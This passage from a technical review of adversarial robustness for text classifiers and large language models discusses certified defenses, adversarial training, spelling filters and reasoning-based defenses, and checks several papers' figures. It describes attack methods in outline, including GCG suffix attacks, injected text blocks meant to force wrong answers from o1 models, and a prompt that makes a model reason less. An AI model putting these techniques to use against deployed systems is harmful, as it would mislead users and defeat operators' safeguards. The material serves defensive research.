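| Training | Film reviews, under attack | Film reviews, certified | Language inference, under attack | Language inference, certified |
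|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Random altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Minimizing the IBP limit | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

For the models in the last row, the proven lower bound is close to the accuracy measured under attack, so worst-case accuracy on film reviews must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. In the row above, worst-case accuracy on language inference could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours. But the training lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 81%.

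These were small networks, and IBP does much worse on deep ones. It treats every range as independent of the others, even when they depend on the same words. If a number lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but IBP returns a range from −1 to 1. Each layer adds this kind of excess width to the ranges it receives. If every layer doubled the width, 12 layers would make the ranges 4,096 times as wide. Transformers, which include BERT and current language models, also multiply uncertain numbers together when they compute attention. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and got no usable result, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth.

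### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to use the vote instead of the model's single prediction on the original text.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, alter the copies by hiding most of the words. Suppose that a text has 30 words and each copy shows 3 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker alters 2 words, the chance that a copy shows neither is

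C(28,3) / C(30,3) = 3,276 / 4,060 = 0.807

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. A copy that hides both altered words is identical to the copy of the original text with the same words hidden, so it gets the same label. Only the other 19.3% of the copies can change their votes. With two classes, a label that has more than 69.3% of the vote on the original text will therefore keep its majority whichever 2 words the attacker alters, and whatever they become.

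| Words altered | Copies that hide them all | Vote needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 49.9% | Impossible |

The method works only if it hides most of the text. If each copy showed 15 of the 30 words, a single altered word would appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough for a guarantee.

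Classifying every possible copy is impractical, so Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 random ones and use a cautious estimate of the vote. Each certificate then has at most a 5% chance of being wrong because of sampling error. They report that over half of the news items in AG News are safe against any change to five words, and over half of the film-review sentences in SST-2 are safe against any change to two.

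These two figures are probably one word too high. The published procedure adds 1 to its count after each successful check and returns the result, so it reports one more word than it has checked. The paper also lists a one-word guarantee for film-review sentences with only 20% of the words hidden. At that rate, one altered word would appear in about 80% of the copies, which rules out any guarantee.

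Zeng and colleagues also relax the condition in the table. They multiply the possible shift in the vote by β, the chance that a copy showing an altered word had the original label before the change. This is valid if β is calculated for the words the attacker will choose, but they estimate it from randomly chosen words and find that it is close to the overall vote share. In the 30-word example, a vote of 68% would pass their test, since 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.193 = 0.549, although the proof requires 69.3%. Attackers look for the words that matter most, so an average over random words can understate the risk.

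Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy on unaltered text. On AG News, accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, it was 92.4% with 20% hidden, 81.4% with 80%, and 49.6% with 90%. Several words in a news item usually indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, such as "love", that most of the copies no longer contain.

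The copies can also contain synonyms instead of gaps. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews this way with BERT, even if the attacker replaces every word. On Amazon reviews, a small convolutional network reached only 24.92%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker uses a synonym table that the defender knows in advance. SAFER's table requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between two words, but TextFooler usually requires only 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover many of TextFooler's replacements.

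A longer list of random replacements makes the vote harder to shift, but it brings in words with other meanings. With a convolutional network on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Raising the limit to 100 words increased certified accuracy to 81.2% and barely changed clean accuracy, at 88.1%. With lists of up to 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbors, then to the neighbors' neighbors, and so on, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including opposites such as "good" and "bad", and "excellent" and "terrible".

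### Insertions, deletions and single characters

The proofs above assume that the text keeps its length. Inserting one word voids them, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Their alternative deletes each word with a fixed probability, such as 90%, and takes a vote over what is left. If an attacker inserts one word, 90% of the copies lose it again and look just like copies of the original. Similar reasoning covers deleted and replaced words. If q is the probability of deletion, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, the number of word edits that the certificate covers is

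r = log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log q, rounded down

With q = 0.9 and a vote of 98% to 2%, this is log 0.52 / log 0.9 = 6.2, so the certificate covers 6 edits. A unanimous vote also gives 6. The table shows the results for classifiers built on RoBERTa, each at its best deletion rate.

| Texts | Average words | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
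| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam and unreliable-news classifiers deleted 90% of the words, so their median of 6 is the most that the formula allows. Deleting more would raise this limit but soon leave very little text. Computer files are much longer, so a larger share of their content can be deleted. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to malware detection and reached a certified accuracy of 91% against edits to 128 bytes, with about 1,000 model runs per file. With an ordinary majority vote, a guarantee of that size requires deleting about 99.5% of the bytes, a rate that would leave about one word of a typical film review.

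*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates the most that a single-character edit can change the correct label's lead over another label. If the lead is 2.3 and one edit can reduce it by at most 1, the prediction is safe against two edits. The proof uses no random sampling, so the guarantee is certain. The paper's small convolutional networks reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% on AG News against one edit and 13.93% against two. The HotFlip attack changed about 4% of the characters in its news articles, which would be eight edits in a 200-character article.

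### Changes outside the limit, and wrong answers inside it

Guarantees that allow only two or six changed words don't cover paraphrases, which can alter nearly every word of a text while keeping its meaning. They don't cover long insertions either. The typical red herring in Akimitsu's economics problems added 37 words. If a system deleted 90% of the words at random, only 2% of the copies (0.9^37) would contain none of the red herring's words, so the vote on the original problem would guarantee almost nothing about the vote on the altered one.

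A certificate that limits only the number of changed words also covers changes that reverse the text's meaning. If the positive vote on "A warm and funny film" is certified against any two word substitutions, the classifier must also call "A dull and unfunny film" positive, which is wrong even though the proof is correct. Certifying against more changes is therefore not always better, especially for short texts whose label depends on a word or two. Restricting substitutions to a synonym table reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because readers often judge that these substitutions change the meaning.

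### A bound on vulnerability

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, links robustness and vulnerability in a general inequality. Let h be a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Its robustness is

R_class = average over x of [1 if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in B(x), otherwise 0]

This is the share of inputs whose answer no allowed change can alter. The vulnerability V is the share of attacked inputs that produce a bad output, averaged over a chosen set of attacks. Maloyan proves that

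V ≤ 1 − R_class

if the model never produces a bad output on unaltered text and every attack stays within B(x). The proof is short. A successful attack turns an acceptable output into a bad one, so it changes the answer, and the input can't be one of those whose answer never changes. If 70 of 100 inputs are stable in this sense, attacks can succeed on at most 30. If the model already gives bad outputs on some unaltered inputs, their share is added to the right-hand side.

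The inequality adds little to the definitions. It gives no method for finding R_class, which would require checking every allowed version of every input. A certificate can provide a lower limit. If proofs cover 74% of the inputs, R_class is at least 0.74, and V is at most 0.26 under the same assumptions. An attack experiment gives only an upper limit on R_class. Maloyan's experiments mostly measure the success of prompt injections, which Maloyan excludes from the bound because they change the text too much.

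For models that write longer replies, Maloyan proposes a measure of output stability, R_stab. It fixes a reference reply, usually the model's own reply to the original prompt, and compares the probabilities of each next token under the original and altered prompts:

D(x, x′) = (1/T) Σ_t JS(p_t(x), p_t(x′))

R_stab = average over x of [1 − the largest D(x, x′) for any x′ in B(x)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and p_t is the model's probability distribution for token t, given the prompt and the reference reply up to that point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the altered prompt reverses them, the divergence is 0.53.

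Because D is an average, it can be small even when a reply contains a serious error. Suppose an altered prompt completely changes the probabilities for one digit of a dose in a 100-token reply and leaves those for every other token unchanged. D is then 0.01, which counts as 99% stability. Maloyan leaves finding a bound for R_stab like the one for R_class as an open problem.

### Certificates for generative models

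A guarantee for a written answer is difficult to define. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that changing one token alters the probabilities of all later ones. If a guarantee required every token to stay the same, a harmless change of wording would count as a failure, while a change from 2.2 g to 2.3 g might matter a great deal. The paper, which studies corrupted training data, instead requires a proof that the output stays out of a set of harmful answers listed in advance. For an untargeted attack, that list would have to include every wrong answer.

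Most published certificates for generative models cover tasks with short answers that a program can count as votes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It reports average guarantees of 1.58 altered words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for GSM8K problems.

These numbers are doubtful as guarantees. The proof assumes that hiding an altered word in a copy removes every trace of it, which is true when a blank replaces the word. CluCERT replaces it with a synonym instead. If an attacker changes "warm" to "tepid", the copies will contain synonyms of "tepid" and no longer match the copies of the original text. CluCERT also uses a language model to select the most important words first, and calculates the guarantee for that shortened text. An attacker who alters the full text could change which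 words the model selects. The results may still show that the vote is stable, but they don't prove that every attack within the limit will fail.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives guarantees for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against non-malicious changes in format and wording. Average guarantee rates ranged from 0% to 64%, depending on the model, the kind of change and the method, and many had very wide margins of error. Such guarantees do not cover an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

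## Trials of defenses

Certificates cover only small changes, so developers usually judge a defense by running attacks against it. The easiest test is to replay altered texts that fooled the original model, but this can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Suppose an attack found altered versions of 80 out of 100 texts that fooled the original model, and the retrained model handles 70 of those 80 correctly. The attack targeted the original model's weaknesses, and a new search on the retrained model might still find versions of 60 of the 100 texts that fool it.

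A fairer test repeats the search for attacks on the defended system, and a stricter one uses an attack designed for that defense. For example, if a service paraphrases every input, an attacker can look for text whose paraphrase is harmful. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites this objection from earlier work.

### Training on altered inputs

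Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even on the most harmful allowed version of each text:

choose θ to minimize the average over x of [maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x)]

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so an attack program stands in for it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this loop:

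1. Attack a random selection of training texts, with the current model as the target, and add 200 altered texts to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the unaltered data.
3. Train the model on them, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

Howe and colleagues used GCG, which searched for a new ten-token suffix for each text, to attack classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. They ran the attack afresh on the trained models instead of reusing old suffixes, so the lower rates reflect resistance to new attacks. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

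The protection also held against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix from likely tokens and got past a perplexity filter in a small test. But the protection depended on where the added string was. When the string was 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Searching for a string at the beginning takes much more computation, so Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed.

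Attackers can also search for longer. For a given model size, when the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker needed less than double the computation to regain the same success rate.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. One target was a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The editing attacks were meant to move an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. The insertion attack added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column gives ranking quality on unaltered text.

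| Trained against | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentence | Clean ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
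| Several kinds combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training against inserted text nearly eliminated vulnerability to insertions but gave no protection against edits. Training against edits helped somewhat with other edits but not with insertions. None of the methods lowered the score on clean inputs.

The success rates are high partly because the search could take up to 512 steps on each passage and ran separately on every trained model. Training against character and word edits more than doubled the average number of steps the search needed, from 122 to 270, with failed searches counted as 512. A study that stopped after 100 steps would probably have reported a much stronger defense, and the paper confirms that shorter searches make its models look more robust than they are.

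### Correcting the spelling first

A filter can correct misspelled words before they reach the model. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a small network to predict each intended word from the typed word's first letter, last letter and unordered middle letters, along with the rest of the sentence. The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For any other word, the filter could keep the typed spelling, use a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or substitute the neutral word "a".

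The target was a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside words of at least four letters.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
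| Recognizer, unknown words left as typed | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, second recognizer for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped against typos, although it worked well for Howe and colleagues. Their attack always put its string in the same place, so a model can learn to ignore it, whereas a typo can appear in any word. Pruthi and colleagues found that their retrained models failed when the attack altered words it had not altered in training. Training on random misspellings reduced worst-case performance, although Maloyan notes that this low-compute method does help with natural typos.

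The version that substitutes "a" was the most robust but not the most accurate at recognizing words. It got 10.6% of heavily misspelled words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the version with a second recognizer. Its advantage is that it turns every unrecognized spelling into the same word, so the attacker has fewer different inputs to try. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the filter's sensitivity, the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of altered versions. For every 100 misspelled versions of a sentence, BERT received about 11 different inputs with this filter, 15 with the second recognizer, and 30 when unknown words passed through.

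Replacing unknown words lowers accuracy when rare words matter. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, substitution replaced some correctly spelled names and reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 84%. Leaving unknown words alone kept clean accuracy at 89%, and accuracy after two edits was 81.5%, compared with 31% without a filter.

The attack tried every allowed single edit against the whole defended system, so the one-edit scores are the worst case for those edits. But the allowed edits favor the defense, because the recognizer ignores the order of inner letters, so swapping them can't affect it, and the attacker was not allowed to change first or last letters. A synonym attack would also get past the filter, because a synonym such as "comical" is spelled correctly.

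Spelling correction has worked less well for large generative models. Zhu and colleagues tried three repairs on Llama-3.1-8B in their typo experiments, with 100 questions per test. These accuracies are calculated from the share of the loss that each repair recovered.

| Repair | BoolQ, neighboring keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, neighboring keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
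| Clean text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Typos, no repair | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spell checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Prompt that mentions the noise | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Model rewrites the text first | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

The spell checker changed scores by one to four questions, which could be chance. Self-repair ruined performance on BoolQ because the model rewrote the passages that contained the answers. Repair by a 70-billion-parameter model was safer. It recovered all of the performance lost to neighboring-key typos on BoolQ, but none of the loss in the other three conditions.

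Zhu and colleagues also built a detector that found most of the damaged words without seeing the originals. Their repair method restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time, and a fluent wrong word can mislead a model more than an obvious typo. Across four models and two tests, the repair never produced a statistically significant gain. Accuracy recovered fully when they supplied the exact original tokens.

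Numbers set a limit on any such filter. If a typo turns 48 into 47, nothing in the number shows that it is wrong.

### Rewarding a model for finding the useful passage

Spelling filters do not protect against distractors. Lee and colleagues, who built the NoisyBench distractor benchmark, tried to train models to ignore distractors. They used training questions with various combinations of distractors and hints (useful background passages that do not state the answer).

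Researchers compared several methods. For prompting, they told the model how to find relevant material in a long input. For supervised training, they trained it to imitate correct answers along with the relevant reference. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers. Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) added a second reward when the model copied or paraphrased useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which another model checked against the known reference. RARE can therefore distinguish an answer based on the right passage from a lucky guess.

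The table gives harmonic means over eleven tests for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Supervised training | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 44.6 (printed as 55.5) | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper reports a score of 55.5 for RARE with random documents, a gain of 55%. But the eleven scores it lists have a harmonic mean of 44.6, a gain of 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 51.0, which doesn't match the reported score either.

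Even the corrected gain depends heavily on one logic test, BBEH-Mini, where RARE scored 33.4 and the answer reward alone scored 15.9. If RARE had also scored 15.9 there, its average would have been 39.4, only 1.3 points above the 38.1 for the answer reward alone. With chats and hard negatives, RARE scored less than two points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The baseline is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 45.2 with random documents, not 35.7. Much of the difference comes from the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where it scores 60.0 in one table and 18.7 in the other. Against the higher baseline, RARE brought no improvement with random documents.

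The larger Qwen3-30B improved by only 2% to 7%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, the harmonic mean quadrupled from 6.3 to 25.6, while the arithmetic mean rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm from supervised training to forgetting, in which new training erases older skills. They also tried three systems that use a language model to refine the prompt or organize the context, but these helped little and sometimes discarded information the model needed. RARE also raised scores on prompts without distractors.

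None of these tests used an attack adapted to the defense. The distractors were fixed and of the same three kinds as in training, although the documents and questions were different. An attacker who knew about RARE might write a passage that looks worth quoting.

### Larger models

Model size alone is an unreliable defense. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest model that Howe and colleagues tested and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation per round and in total.

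Results for typos are more favorable to larger models. Swapping letters in 10% of the words lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K by 13 points, compared with 28 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Neighboring-key typos lowered the larger model's score by only one point. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger Qwen3 models also held up better on competition mathematics, though they still lost accuracy. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across four models, greater size did not eliminate the vulnerability to Korean typos. Korean keyboards build each syllable from several keystrokes, so one slip can produce a different valid syllable or break the syllable apart.

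Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that robustness to distractors generally improved with size but leveled off, with the two largest models performing almost identically. Large models were also less affected by mistakes in a partial solution supplied with a problem. In *Fragile Thoughts*, an arithmetic error in the partial solution lowered accuracy by 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B, and by much more for small models.

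These comparisons applied the same kinds of typos, distractors or errors to every model, without searching for each model's weak points. Howe and colleagues did search for them, and found the least consistent benefit from model size.

### More reasoning before the answer

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from tests of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Zaremba and colleagues gave them arithmetic and competition problems with a marked block of text that the instructions told them to ignore. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the models give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one.

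One attack filled the block with examples that gave the wrong kind of answer. In another, a language model rewrote the block up to 25 times, learning from each failure. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell toward zero as the target model reasoned longer. It sometimes rose at first, because the target needs some computation to produce the answer the attacker wants, such as seven times the correct one.

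The rewriting attack and a white-box attack both adapted to the target's responses. The white-box attack optimized embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. More reasoning usually helped against it too, but with enough optimized embeddings it still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested. Zaremba and colleagues also attacked the defense itself with a prompt that makes the model think less. This prompt was much more effective on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

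This experiment is weaker evidence about untargeted attacks because it counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted 42 and the correct answer was 58, an answer of 17 counted as a failed attack. The models also had information about which text to ignore, which they would not have for a problem with typos or a red herring.

In those harder conditions, step-by-step reasoning had mixed results. On GSM8K with swapped letters, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 70%. It raised accuracy on clean text even more, from 42% to 90%, so the loss from swapped letters grew from 2 percentage points to 20. On text with neighboring-key typos, GPT-5.4 answered about 23 fewer questions out of 400 correctly with reasoning than without it.

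Longer reasoning can also give a distractor more chances to mislead the model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned longer, though it did not fall on standard arithmetic tests. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each NoisyBench question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every test they examined. Question difficulty can't explain this pattern, because they compared answers to the same question. But the experiment did not set how long the model reasoned, so confusion might have caused both the longer answers and the errors.

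*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and so helps most in models already robust to attack. This could explain why reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typos, which split words into unfamiliar tokens, but it does not easily explain the distractor results, because hard negatives are ordinary prose.
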